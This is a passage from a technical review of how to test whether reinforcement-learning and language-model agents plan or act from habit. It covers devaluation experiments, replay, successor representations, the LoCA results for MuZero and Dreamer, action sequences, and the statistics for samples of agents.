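| 3 | Tones, then straight to the final choices | 40% |
| 3 | Tones, then three minutes of rest | 54% |
| 4A | No tones | 55% |
| 4A | Tones during the final choices | 46% |
| 4B | No tones | 46% |
| 4B | Tones during the final choices | 48% |

In the third and most telling experiment, participants who rested while listening to Prokofiev changed their preference more than those who went straight on (p < 0.05), even though they learned nothing new about the task during the rest. Counting tones during the final choices made no reliable difference, although it should hinder planning at that point. Both results fit the idea that people update stored values during quiet moments.

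People who counted tones while learning the later rewards also learned them less well, choosing the better option 70% of the time in the first experiment, compared with 84% for the others. A careful planner should not have switched to B at all, because the final choices were rewarded only for the button itself. Some participants may have misunderstood this and planned two steps ahead. People still chose B nearly half the time after Gershman and colleagues made the instructions clearer in experiment 4B, but the researchers accept that they can't rule out every version of planning.

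Brain recordings give the replay account some support. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, scanned 24 people in a similar task. The more a person's brain activity during rest resembled activity from earlier parts of the task, the more they later adapted to changed rewards. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, people heard about a change in rewards before a rest, and during the rest their brain activity followed the sequences of pictures they later chose (p = 0.02). These are correlations, so they can't show that replay caused the better choices.

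### How to detect replay in an artificial agent

How much an artificial agent replays depends on how many updates its software runs, not on how much time passes. The experimenter can make several copies of the agent after devaluation, give them 0, 100 or 10,000 replay updates, freeze them and run the same choice test. If the agent avoids the key only after many updates, its avoidance depends on replay. In the simulations by Russek and colleagues, Dyna passed reward, transition and policy revaluations with enough replay, and failed all three without it. A version that used replay to update a successor representation still passed the reward revaluation without enough replay, because its stored predictions were enough for that test.

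Many agents also replay old experience during the devaluation phase, so removing the pause before the test doesn't fully block replay. To block it, the experimenter has to delete the agent's stored memories of fetching the key before devaluation starts and stop any learned model from generating new ones. If the value of fetching the key still falls, the more likely cause is a feature that the key and chest share.

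Changing the value a second time is another way to check whether an agent depends on replay. The experimenter devalues the chest, allows plenty of replay, and then restores the chest's value while blocking replay. A planner and an agent with a successor representation both go back to fetching the key at once. An agent that depends on replay keeps avoiding the key, because nothing has updated its stored value for fetching it.

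Language-model agents that keep notes can do something similar. A model that reads that chests are worthless might write "ignore keys from now on", and later just follow the note. The experimenter can delete the notes before the test and leave only the original statement about chests.

### Taking the goal or need as an input

An agent can also adapt without new learning if its input includes its current goals or needs. If the robot described earlier had trained with full batteries as well as low ones, it could have learned to turn away from its charger whenever the battery reading was high.

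Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks with Motivation*, built early agents of this kind. Their Q-networks received the agent's position and a list of numbers for its current needs. In one task, the agent moved around four rooms that supplied water, food, sleep and work. Entering a room reset the matching need to zero, while the other needs grew with every step up to a limit. When the limit was high, the best strategy was to tour all four rooms, which earned an average of 10/3 points per step, compared with 1 for moving back and forth between two rooms. The networks generally found the best strategy for their limit. When the researchers blanked out the needs in the input, only one network in 41 learned to make the tour.

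Shuvaev and colleagues trained a separate network for each limit, so that comparison shows more about what needs contribute to learning than about how one agent adapts. Their second task is closer to a devaluation test. A single-layer network received its position on a map of cities and a list of the cities it had to visit. Given random sets of three targets, it took the shortest route 82% of the time. Changing the list changed the route immediately, although the network's weights stayed the same and it had no procedure for searching routes.

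Newer goal-conditioned agents use the same idea, with a policy that takes the current state and a goal and returns an action. Suppose such an agent receives two numbers, c for the worth of an open chest and b for that of a lit beacon. It trains on many runs with c = 1 and b = 0, and many with c = 0 and b = 1. When the experimenter sets c to 0 and b to 1 for a choice test, the agent fetches the torch. It would do so even if it had learned only two rules, one for each setting.

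Reward combinations absent from training are a harder test. Suppose the chest is worth c = 1 and the beacon b = 2. An agent that knows the key opens the chest nine times in ten and the torch lights the beacon eight times in ten should value the key at 0.9 and the torch at 1.6. An agent with two memorised rules has no rule for this case. The experimenter should try several such combinations, including some where neither object is worth fetching, because an agent choosing once between two objects will be right half the time by luck.

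But an agent can pass these tests too without looking ahead. If the network has learned that the key is worth 0.9 × c and the torch 0.8 × b, it will give the right answer for any c and b. The numbers 0.9 and 0.8 are stored predictions, like entries in a successor representation. To detect that the agent relies on them, the experimenter has to change which object leads to which outcome, for instance by making the torch open the chest and the key light the beacon, and let the agent learn of this only at the chest and the beacon.

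For a language model, the prompt acts as the goal input, and the sentence "Chests are now worth 0 points" changes that input. If the model was trained on thousands of stories about keys and treasure, its training data may well include some version of this combination. Invented objects with arbitrary connections, described only in the prompt, are a better test of whether the model uses the connections it was just given.

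### Whether these agents are false positives

If an experiment is used to find out whether an agent plans at the moment of choice, all three mechanisms can produce false positives. It is harder to say whether they make an agent goal-directed, because the definition requires the agent to use knowledge of the outcome and its current worth but does not require it to plan.

The successor representation seems to meet that definition. In the example, the number 0.81 records that picking up the key leads to an open chest, R records what an open chest is currently worth, and the agent multiplies them when it chooses. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* calls such behaviour "not fully goal-directed", because it adapts poorly to new transitions, and Momennejad and others described it as a subtler kind of habit. This criticism has some merit, since the agent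 with the changed lock has learned that the key doesn't work and fetches it anyway. But the agent does this because it has not updated its prediction of what picking up the key leads to, and it still responds correctly to the chest's worth.

Replay is harder to judge. The frozen agent chooses using only a stored value, and restoring the chest's worth without replay has no effect on its choice. So the trained policy is not goal-directed during the test, and the pass is a false positive for the policy. But the whole system, including the process that updates the policy, did combine knowledge of where the key leads with the chest's new worth. An experimenter who will deploy the agent with replay running may care more about the whole system.

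Whether an agent with a goal input is goal-directed depends on what it learned. If it only memorised two rules, one for each goal, it is no more goal-directed than a rat that presses one lever when a light is on and another when it is off. But *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which an observer can reconstruct from the agent's choices. The original proof assumed that the agent could see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of that state, and to less general agents.

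These proofs make it unreasonable to dismiss every goal-conditioned policy as a set of reflexes, but they don't show that the agent runs its model forward when it chooses. In the three-state example, anyone who knows γ can recover every single-step transition by inverting the original successor table as a matrix. The agent never does this, so it can't use the information to get round a changed lock. The proofs also assume that the agent is competent across many goals, and a choice between a key and a torch tests only two.

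Someone worried that an agent has come to value keys for their own sake usually needs to know whether it responds to changes in the chest's value, and whether it planned makes little difference. Planning becomes important when the key stops working. An agent with a successor representation will then keep collecting keys, even though it would stop immediately if chests lost their value. An observer could easily conclude that it wants the keys for their own sake. For the same reason, the fact that Arghal and colleagues' language model collected useless keys is weak evidence of what it would do if its goal became worthless.

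## Planning agents that fail devaluation tests

A planning agent that relies on a wrong or outdated prediction will keep performing an action after the outcome has lost its value, so it may look habitual. In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) simulated an animal that stores no action values and plans every choice. In some conditions, it kept pressing a lever for pellets that it refused to eat.

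### Sorting experience into separate contexts

The simulated animal assumes that the rules of its world may differ between hidden contexts, an idea that psychologists call latent-cause inference. It is given the value of each event: 1 for the pleasure of eating a pellet, −3 for illness and 0 for a neutral ending. It must learn which actions lead to which events, and it counts these pairings separately for each context.

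On each trial, the agent notes whether a lever is present, what the surroundings look like, where the trial starts and what its actions lead to. It then works out which context the trial probably belongs to:

P(known context k) ∝ N(k) × P(observations | k)

P(new context) ∝ α × P(observations | new)

Here N(k) is the number of earlier trials in context k, and α sets how readily the agent assumes a new context. Garrett and colleagues set α to one ten-millionth, so the agent strongly favours explaining everything with few contexts. The agent adds its latest observation to the counts for the context it infers. To choose an action, it averages the predictions of all the contexts, weighted by their probabilities, and plans from the result.

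Suppose the agent assigns its good pellets to context 1 and its bad pellets to context 2. The lever test looks like context 1, where pressing leads to a pellet and a pellet leads to pleasure, so the agent plans from the context 1 counts and presses the lever.

The researchers ran 20 simulations of each condition, with four agents in each. As in the rat experiments, they compared agents that experienced illness paired with pellets to agents that experienced the two separately.

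| Training trials | Where the pellets turned bad | Less pressing than controls? | Refused free pellets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Training context | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| 30 | Different context | No (p = 0.87) | Yes |
| 60 | Training context | Not reliably (p = 0.16) | Yes |

The first two rows match the rats that fell ill in either the lever chamber or their home cages. The third row resembles Adams's overtrained rats, although this agent can't form habits.

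A rough calculation with the model's settings shows why longer training has this effect. Suppose the agent presses the lever and eats on every training trial, then gets its first bad pellet in the same chamber with the lever removed. After 30 training trials, the odds that this trial belongs to a new context are about 1 to 15,000. After 60, they rise to about 1 to 1,300, because the agent has seen the lever and good pellets more often, which makes the new trial more surprising. If the chamber is also different, the odds after 30 trials are 2 to 1 in favour of a new context.

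The odds are only 1 to 1,300, but the simulation tracks 3,000 possible ways of sorting the trials, so about two of them should open a new context at the first bad pellet after long training. After short training, usually none will. Any sorting that opens a new context will predict the next bad pellets much better than the others, and so come to dominate.

The agent refuses free pellets because the consumption test, like the trials with bad pellets, has no lever and starts with a pellet already there. In these simulations, planning produced both this refusal and continued lever pressing, a combination that researchers usually take as strong evidence of habit.

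The simulations show only that this could happen in rats. Garrett and colleagues think that animals probably have habits as well, and they acknowledge that their model explains devaluation by satiety less easily, because a full stomach is itself a cue to the context and would tend to discourage pressing. The model also does not easily explain why animals keep pressing when it no longer affects the supply of food, since an agent that inferred a new context would have no reason to expect pressing to work there.

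For the key-and-chest agent, this means that devaluing the chest in the training maze may not be enough after long training. To check, the experimenter can add a cue, such as a blue lamp, to the devaluation phase and then run the choice test with and without it. If the agent avoids the key only when the lamp is on, it has learned that chests are worthless but has tied this knowledge to the lamp. Control agents should see the same lamp while chests still give reward, in case the lamp disrupts behaviour. If the agent has a readable world model, the experimenter can also check what reward it predicts for fetching the key and opening the chest, with the lamp off and then on.

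### A local change with distant consequences

Machine-learning researchers have used the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, described earlier, to find other causes of failure. After ordinary training, the reward at one goal, T1, drops from 4 to 1, while the reward at another goal, T2, stays at 2. The agent then trains only in a small zone around T1. A one-way boundary keeps it inside, and it gets no signal that the task has changed. At intervals, the experimenters freeze learning and test the agent from starting points outside the zone.

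*The LoCA Regret* uses a grid of 25 by 4 squares with a discount factor of 0.97. If every move succeeds, a reward loses half its value over about 23 steps. An agent should therefore head for T1 before the change and T2 afterwards, unless the other is at least 23 steps closer, so a change in one corner reverses the best direction almost everywhere.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* compares three planners on a version of this grid in which a quarter of moves go in a random direction. Each planner learns a model of the environment and uses it to update the value of one square at every step. They differ in how far ahead their models predict and which square they update. The table includes Sarsa, a model-free learner, for comparison.

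| Agent | Squares whose values it updates | Behaviour after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model | Random squares | Goes to T2 and earns 2 |
| One-step model | Only the square it is on | Mostly moves back and forth and earns 0 |
| Two-step model | Random squares | Mostly moves back and forth and earns 0 |
| Sarsa, no model | Squares it has recently visited | Still goes to T1 and earns 1 |

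All three planners had learned the original task about equally well. After the change, two of them earned less than the agent that couldn't plan. An experimenter who counted only visits to T1 would have seen a sharp drop for both planners and called them sensitive to the devaluation. Counting visits to T2 as well shows that neither had found the better goal.

Updating only the current square can leave an agent stuck in the corridor leading to T1. Suppose the zone covers the last three squares before T1, and the agent has updated them, so the first square inside the zone is now worth 0.94. The two squares just outside keep their old values of 3.65 at the boundary and 3.54 one step back. At the boundary, the agent steps back because the square behind it is worth more than the one ahead. It then steps forward again because the boundary square has the higher value. Since learning is off during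 the test, these values don't change, and the agent keeps moving between the two squares.

The two-step planner fails for a different reason. Its model, like a successor representation, depends on the old policy. It predicts where the agent will be two steps after choosing an action, based on the second step the agent used to take. Outside the zone, that step was usually towards T1.

*The LoCA Regret* shows that multi-step models have an advantage in ordinary training. It measures regret by adding up training steps, weighted by how often the agent still fails to reach the better goal. When agents learned the second task from scratch, regret was 42,980 with a one-step model and 34,510 with a five-step model. When they had first learned the original task and then seen the local change, regret was 1,680 with the one-step model and 34,770 with the five-step model. Comparing the models only by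 how fast they learn one task would therefore favor the five-step model, even though it adapted far worse to the change.

### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

The same weaknesses appear in much larger systems. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by searching with a learned model, had to drive an underpowered car either up a hill or to a stop in the valley. Its best regret after the local change was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa and 0 for ideal planning, so it had applied some but not all of the new information in states far from the change.

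MuZero searches only a limited number of steps ahead and relies on stored values beyond that. It learns those values partly from targets that it calculated and saved when it last visited each state. Outside the zone, the saved targets still reflect a T1 worth 4. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity* suggests that these outdated targets partly explain MuZero's difficulty, which makes it similar to the planner that updated only its current square.

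PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn a world model from images. PlaNet uses the model to search for good actions each time it has to act, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined experience that the model generates. In the LoCA version of a reaching task, each agent controlled a two-jointed arm that had to reach one of two targets. Neither agent adapted after the reward at one of the targets, T1, changed.

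PlaNet's failure is a clearer example than DreamerV2's of a planner persisting in its old behavior, because PlaNet searches through predicted results during the test itself. Like Dyna, DreamerV2 uses a model-based algorithm for training, but its trained policy chooses actions without looking ahead.

Both agents failed because they train their world models on samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer. When the researchers kept the old experience in the buffer, the models continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the change, DreamerV2 learned the right reward for T1 but lost its predictions for the rest of the environment, including T2. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train only on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

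The first problem can make persistence reasonable. In a later experiment, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 for T1 after the change. Given that prediction, T1 is still a better choice than T2, which is worth 2. A model that simply averages its records will predict 2.5 when half of them are old, and it will need more than two new records for every old one before its prediction for T1 falls below 2.

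An experimenter can distinguish these causes by reading the agent's predictions and then repairing one part of a copy.

| Cause | What the agent's predictions show | Repair to try on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Values updated only where the agent is | Correct rewards for both goals, but outdated values far from T1 | Use the model to update values everywhere, without new experience |
| Model tied to the old policy | Correct rewards for both goals, but multi-step predictions that follow the old route | Train a one-step model on the same records |
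| Stale records | Too high a reward for T1 | Delete the old records from around T1 |
| Forgetting | Correct reward for T1, wrong reward for T2 | Restore the old records from everywhere else |

If a repair makes the copy go to T2, it has probably addressed the cause. The last row also shows why it is important to check both outcomes, since an experimenter who checked only whether the agent had learned T1's new reward would find nothing wrong.

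### Retraining everywhere as a control

The LoCA test can include a third phase, in which the agent retrains throughout the environment with the new rewards. This phase shows whether the agent can learn the new task at all.

All three grid planners recovered in the third phase. The two that had failed earlier could evidently learn the new task, so their problem was applying what they learned in the zone to places they hadn't revisited. DreamerV2 did not recover when it kept old records in its buffer. No tested setting reached even 80% of the best possible score in the third phase, and the agent remained stuck at the poorer target after much longer training. Because it couldn't adapt even with access to the whole environment, its earlier failure is weak evidence about planning in particular. When its buffer was emptied, it passed 80% in the first and third phases but still failed the second.

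Recovery in the third phase does not show that an agent plans, because a model-free learner also recovers once it can revisit everything. The speed of recovery is hard to interpret too, since better exploration or a better representation of the environment can increase it.

An agent's performance in the first phase also needs checking. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity* describes a planner that explored too little and, in most runs, learned to go only to T2. T2 was the wrong goal at first but became the right one when T1 lost value, so the agent then did well without changing its behaviour. An agent that never learned to prefer the chest could pass a devaluation test in the same way, which is why the researchers draw no conclusions about agents that perform poorly before the change.

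After the main test, the experimenter can copy the key-and-chest agent and run the third phase on the copy, with learning on and the whole maze open. If the copy soon stops fetching the key, it can learn that the trip is pointless, and the experimenter can look for what prevented the original from working this out. If the copy keeps fetching the key for thousands of runs, the experimenter should first check its exploration, learning rate and stored records.

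### Repairs and newer agents

Planning does not inherently cause these failures. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity* reports that a planner with a simpler, linear model adapted almost perfectly, because learning about one situation affected its predictions for only a few others. A neural-network version of the same planner failed regardless of buffer size.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting* solved this in 2023 by changing which records the agent deletes. An ordinary full buffer drops its oldest record. The modified buffer drops the oldest record in the neighbourhood of the latest experience, so new visits to T1 replace old visits to T1 and the records of T2 are kept. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the neural-network planner all adapted. DreamerV2 predicted about 1 for T1 and retained what it had learned about T2.

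One agent without this repair, a planner with a large ordinary buffer, did almost perfectly in a small grid for a while after the change and then got worse. At first, the new records from T1 outnumbered the old ones, and the buffer still held plenty of records from elsewhere. As training in the zone continued, those other records became too scarce. An experimenter could have called the same agent adaptive or insensitive depending on when the test took place, so it is better to test several copies after devaluation phases of different lengths.

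Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) made adaptation faster in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents divide the environment into regions and learn a separate reward predictor for each. When a reward looks unusual, the agent clears the records for that region and retrains only that region's predictor. The method also worked when the rewards were noisy and when the zone around T1 became slippery.

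However, the agents group places by the rewards found there, which particularly suits a test with two rewarding goals. They consistently divided the environment into three regions: T1, T2 and everywhere else. Both repairs also depend on good exploration at the start of training, and it is unclear how well they work in larger environments where many places give similar rewards.

DreamerV3 and more recent world-model agents appear to have no published LoCA results, so the failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 shouldn't be assumed to apply to them. In a related experiment in *Adaptive World Models* (2024), a standard Dreamer agent struggled when its target speed changed, while agents that received information about the current task adapted. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car adjusted to a single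 change in its handling in about 10,000 steps, but leaves changes in reward to future work. The car could also gather new experience wherever it drove, so the experiment resembles LoCA's third phase more than its second.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes another reason agents persist with old behavior. DreamerV2 had learned a long route around lava and kept using it after a shorter route became available. Because the long route still reached the goal, the agent never gathered the experience that would have corrected its model. An experimenter can test for this failure to explore by placing the agent directly on the new route.

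*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from the LoCA results that learning a model and searching with it do not guarantee that an agent can revise the outdated part and keep the rest. It also notes that the test covers only a narrow, local change in reward, so an agent that passes may still fail when several things change at once.

### Choosing whole sequences of actions

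A planner can also miss a change because it plans in large units, much as people tie their shoes without considering each movement. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, propose that many apparent habits work this way. With practice, actions that always occur in the same order join into a sequence. The planner then chooses the whole sequence based on its usual outcome, without considering the events within it.

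Suppose the key-and-chest agent has often fetched the key, opened the chest and walked to an exit. It now treats these actions as one unit that ends at the exit and brings 1 point. The experimenter devalues the chest by starting the agent beside it. The agent learns that opening a chest brings nothing, but it has not run the whole sequence since the change, so it still expects the sequence to bring 1 point. It therefore goes for the key even if fetching a torch would bring 0.5 points.

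Dezfouli and colleagues apply this idea to overtrained rats. A rat repeatedly presses the lever, visits the food tray and returns to the lever. If going to the tray and pressing again become one unit, the rat gets the food partway through that unit, and devaluing the food does not change the unit's value.

They predicted that the units would break up during a long test without rewards, because working quickly is less useful when there is nothing to earn. To test this, they trained 20 rats to press for sugar water until each had earned about 450 rewards, then made half of the rats averse to the sugar water. In the first five minutes of extinction, the two groups pressed about equally (p = 0.91). In the last five minutes, the averse rats pressed less (p = 0.016).

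This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which the gap between groups is widest early in the test. An experimenter who analysed only the first five minutes would have called these rats habitual. But the result doesn't show that sequences were responsible. As the researchers acknowledge, the missing food might have brought back goal-directed control by acting as a change of context or a sign that the world had become unpredictable.

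The evidence from people is more direct. Fifteen participants did a version of the two-step task. When they repeated their first choice after a reward, they also tended to repeat their second, even when the first had led to a different state and the old second choice no longer made sense. They seem to have picked both actions together at the start.

Dezfouli and colleagues argue that such action sequences can account for behaviour that others attribute to model-free learning. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, show that this explanation works only for a certain kind of reward. In the usual task, every success ends with the same picture of money. A planner that carried out a sequence without noticing a rare transition would learn only that the sequence was rewarded, and would repeat it, as a model-free learner would.

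Morris and Cushman instead used rewards from −5 to 5 points and showed participants which final choice had earned them. A planner can then tell which place the reward came from and work out the best way back. In simulations of this version, planners that used sequences no longer looked model-free (p = 0.57). But the 96 people in the analysis still looked model-free (p < 0.0001), and they also showed signs of using sequences. People therefore seem to use both model-free learning and sequences, which weakens the claim that sequences explain all apparent habits, though they may still explain some.

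An experimenter can test whether an artificial agent uses sequences by varying where in the run the devalued outcome falls. One group of agents trains in a maze where opening the chest ends the run. Another group has to walk on to an exit after opening it.

| Agent | Chest ends the run | Chest comes partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that considers each step | Leaves the key | Leaves the key |
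| Planner that chooses whole sequences | Leaves the key | Fetches the key |
| Agent with cached values | Fetches the key | Fetches the key |

The middle row applies only to a planner that looks up the current worth of the place where a sequence ends. A planner that stores only a total reward for each sequence will fetch the key in both mazes, like the caching agent.

A second check is to interrupt the sequence. Dezfouli and colleagues mention a monkey that had learned to press several buttons in order and carried on to the last one even when its reward arrived early. In the maze, the experimenter can put an extra chest beside the key while chests still give reward. An agent that considers each step should open the extra chest at once, whereas one running through a sequence may walk past it to the usual chest.

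Experimenters can also prevent sequences from forming by varying the order of actions during training. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that rats trained with two levers stay sensitive to devaluation after long practice because they can't predict which lever they will press next, so no sequence forms. For a language-model agent, the equivalent of a sequence might be a saved script that fetches the key, opens the chest and returns in a single tool call. The model may choose the script by its name without evaluating what each line does. The experimenter can remove the script, leave the separate tools in place, and see whether the model still fetches the key.

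## Combining the controls in one experiment

Each control rules out only some explanations of a change in behaviour. Experimenters can copy a trained artificial agent and apply each of the main controls to a separate copy, which they cannot do with a rat.

### The protocol

The maze contains two tools, a key and a torch, and two prizes, a chest and a beacon. For half the agents, the key opens the chest and the torch lights the beacon. For the other half, the pairings are reversed. Each prize earns 1 point, and the tools are equally far from the start.

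1. The experimenter writes down the main measure, the number of agents, the rules for excluding an agent and the smallest effect that would matter. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of memory in reinforcement-learning agents, recorded its plan along with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text.
2. The agents train separately from different random starting points, with both tools available in every run. In many rat experiments, the animal first meets both levers together in the choice test, and Watson and colleagues warn that it may notice the change.
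3. The experimenter checks that each agent fetches both tools and takes both prizes when they are within reach.
4. The experimenter makes seven copies of each agent and gives each copy a different experience, as the table below shows. The copies start beside the prizes with the tools in hand, so they never fetch a tool. All seven phases are equally long, and the experimenter blocks replay of earlier trips.
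5. A further copy of each copy takes the consumption test.
6. The choice test begins at the start of the maze, with learning off. It consists of 100 runs, each of which ends when the agent reaches a prize.
7. Further copies retrain in the whole maze with learning on.

| Copy | What the agent experiences beside the prizes |
|---|---|
| Chest devalued | The chest opens but pays 0, and the beacon pays 1 |
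| Beacon devalued | The beacon lights but pays 0, and the chest pays 1 |
| Sham for the chest | An object resembling the chest pays 0, and both prizes pay 1 |
| Sham for the beacon | An object resembling the beacon pays 0, and both prizes pay 1 |
| Chest tool fails | The tool no longer opens the chest, and the beacon pays 1 |
| Beacon tool fails | The tool no longer lights the beacon, and the chest pays 1 |
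| Unchanged | Both prizes pay 1 |

The main measure is which tool the agent fetches first. For each run, the experimenter also records whether the agent fetches neither tool, what path it takes and how the run ends.

The order resembles that of the human experiment in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*. Halfway through training, participants picked ten coins from a mixture of gold and silver, which gave a baseline. They picked ten again after learning that the piggy bank for one kind was full, and then chose between the two actions for 90 seconds without feedback.

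Research on rats gives a good reason to vary both the value of an outcome and whether the agent's action affects it. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* describes an experiment in which damage to the insular cortex made rats insensitive to devaluation, but they still adjusted their behavior when their action stopped affecting whether food arrived. Researchers who ran only one of these tests would have concluded that the region was either necessary for goal-directed action or unimportant to it, depending on the test.

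Training with two tools may keep agents from forming habits, as it seems to in rats. An experimenter who wants to know whether a kind of agent forms habits should therefore also train a group with one tool and one prize.

### What each kind of agent should do

In the table below, "shifts" means the agent switches from the affected tool to the other one. "Same" means it fetches both as before, and "fewer" means it fetches both less often but in the same proportion. The last column marks the pairs of rows that none of the tests can tell apart.

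| Agent or problem | Choice test | Sham change | Consumption test | Transition revaluation | Retraining | Not separated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Shifts | Same | Takes the valued prize | Shifts | Shifts | – |
| Cached values | Same | Same | Takes the valued prize | Same | Shifts | Planner that infers a new context |
| Successor representation | Shifts | Same | Takes the valued prize | Same | Shifts | – |
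| General decline | Fewer | Fewer | Takes the valued prize, but less often | Fewer | Shifts, if activity recovers | Generalization decrement |
| Generalization decrement | Fewer | Fewer | Takes the valued prize, perhaps less often | Fewer | Shifts | General decline; planner that forgets |
| Planner that forgets | Fewer | Fewer | Takes the valued prize | Fewer | Shifts | Generalization decrement |
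| Planner that infers a new context | Same | Same | Takes the valued prize | Same | Shifts | Cached values |

The table assumes that the agents with a general decline or a generalization decrement otherwise rely on cached values. A planner with either problem would shift its choices and also fetch fewer tools. The table also assumes that the planner that forgets has lost its predictions of what the tools lead to, because it spent the whole phase beside the prizes. If it forgot only which tool goes with which prize, it might fetch both tools as often as before and so look like an agent with cached values.

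Three pairs of explanations need further evidence to distinguish them. A cue from the devaluation phase, such as a lamp, should change the behavior of a planner that inferred a new context, but not that of an agent using cached values. The agent's path and its performance on an unrelated skill help distinguish a general decline from a decrement. To distinguish a decrement from forgetting, the experimenter can restore the planner's old records of the start of the maze and see whether its performance recovers.

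Retraining detects an agent that can't learn. Every agent in the table can learn, so retraining doesn't distinguish between them. The sham change also detects a kind of agent that isn't in the table, one whose lower value for the chest has spread to the tool. That agent would shift after both the real change and the sham.

### The main contrast

Let A be the key and B the torch, and let P(A) be the key's share of the runs in which the agent fetches either tool. The main result for each agent is:

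D = P(A | A's outcome devalued) − P(A | B's outcome devalued)

D is −1 if the agent always avoids the tool for the devalued prize, and 0 if devaluation doesn't affect its choice. The planner from the earlier softmax example (inverse temperature 2) would choose the key 12% of the time in one copy and 88% in the other, so its D would be −0.76.

A fixed preference cancels out of D, as it does with counterbalancing. An agent that fetched the key in 90% of runs, whichever prize had lost its value, would have a D of 0.

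The experimenter calculates the same contrast for the two sham copies and subtracts it from D.

Comparing D with the contrast for the copies whose tools failed helps identify an agent that mixes strategies. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a planner, an agent with cached values and any blend of the two should each respond as strongly to a change in rewards as to a change in transitions. A blend might score −0.4 on both, whereas an agent with a successor representation would score close to 0 after the tools fail.

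### Why agents are the sample

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a single rat and a learning algorithm to a subspecies. Two agents with the same algorithm can differ because they started with different random weights or had different experiences in training. Testing one agent repeatedly, like running one rat through a maze a thousand times, teaches us a lot about that individual but very little about how much others vary.

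The following numbers are invented. Six independently trained agents each complete 100 test runs per copy.

| Agent | P(A), A's outcome devalued | P(A), B's outcome devalued | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 |

Across the six agents, D has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.41, which gives a standard error of 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.80 to 0.06. Because it includes zero, these results don't establish that the algorithm usually produces sensitivity to devaluation.

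Treating all 1,200 runs as independent would give a standard error of only 0.027 and an interval from −0.42 to −0.31, which would make the result look overwhelming. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and recommends reducing each independent run of an experiment to one number before calculating any statistics. Here, that number is an agent's D. Treating the twelve copies as twelve separate agents would also be wrong, and would give a standard error of 0.12.

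Increasing the test runs per copy from 100 to 1,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.167 to about 0.165, because nearly all of the variation is between agents. Training 24 agents would halve the standard error.

The mean also describes none of the six agents well, since three clearly avoid the tool for the devalued prize and three don't. Watson and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a study of people, where about a third responded more for the valuable food and the rest responded about equally for both foods. The average difference was significant, so researchers using a conventional analysis would have called the whole group goal-directed. Experimenters should therefore show every agent's result.

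The number of agents needed depends on this spread. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between training runs, finding a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per condition, and finding one of 2 points takes about 99. Halving the effect quadruples the number. For D, which already compares two copies of the same agent, the approximate formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true mean of size Δ is:

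number of agents = 7.85 × (standard deviation of D)² / Δ²

With the invented spread of 0.41, detecting a mean of −0.2 would take about 33 agents.

If someone wants to know only about one agent, such as a language model already in use, runs of that agent are the right sample. The conclusion applies to that model in the kinds of maze tested. Fine-tuning several copies of the model would support a broader claim about the fine-tuning, but the copies would all share whatever the original model learned.

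### When devaluation seems to have no effect

A D close to 0 may not mean that the agent acts from habit. Watson and colleagues point out that a non-significant difference can also come from noise or too small a sample, and that many animal studies are too small to detect the effects they test for.

Artificial-agent studies can have the same problem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the example of an event that occurs in none of eight training runs, where the 95% interval for its true frequency still reaches 37%. So if none of eight agents responds to devaluation, more than a third of the agents the algorithm produces might still respond.

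To argue that an effect is absent, the experimenter needs to set a margin in advance and show that the plausible values of D all lie within it. Suppose values between −0.1 and 0.1 are too small to matter. Two invented experiments with ten agents each both find a mean D of −0.02:

| Standard deviation of D | 90% interval for the mean | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.04 | Any average effect is probably too small to matter |
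| 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.15 | An effect large enough to matter remains possible |

Neither mean differs significantly from 0, but only the first experiment supports the claim that devaluation made little difference on average. (The 90% interval is the usual choice for this purpose because the experimenter tests each end of the margin at the 5% level.)

The margin must also be small compared with the size of a planner's D under the same conditions. At an inverse temperature of 2, a planner's D is −0.76, far outside the margin. At 0.1, it is only −0.05, so even a perfect planner would fall inside the margin and the test could not detect planning.

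The five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in people show how much work a convincing null result takes. They compared shorter with longer training, expecting longer training to make people less sensitive to devaluation. The Bayes factor in the table is how many times more likely the data are under a model without a difference in sensitivity than under a model with one.
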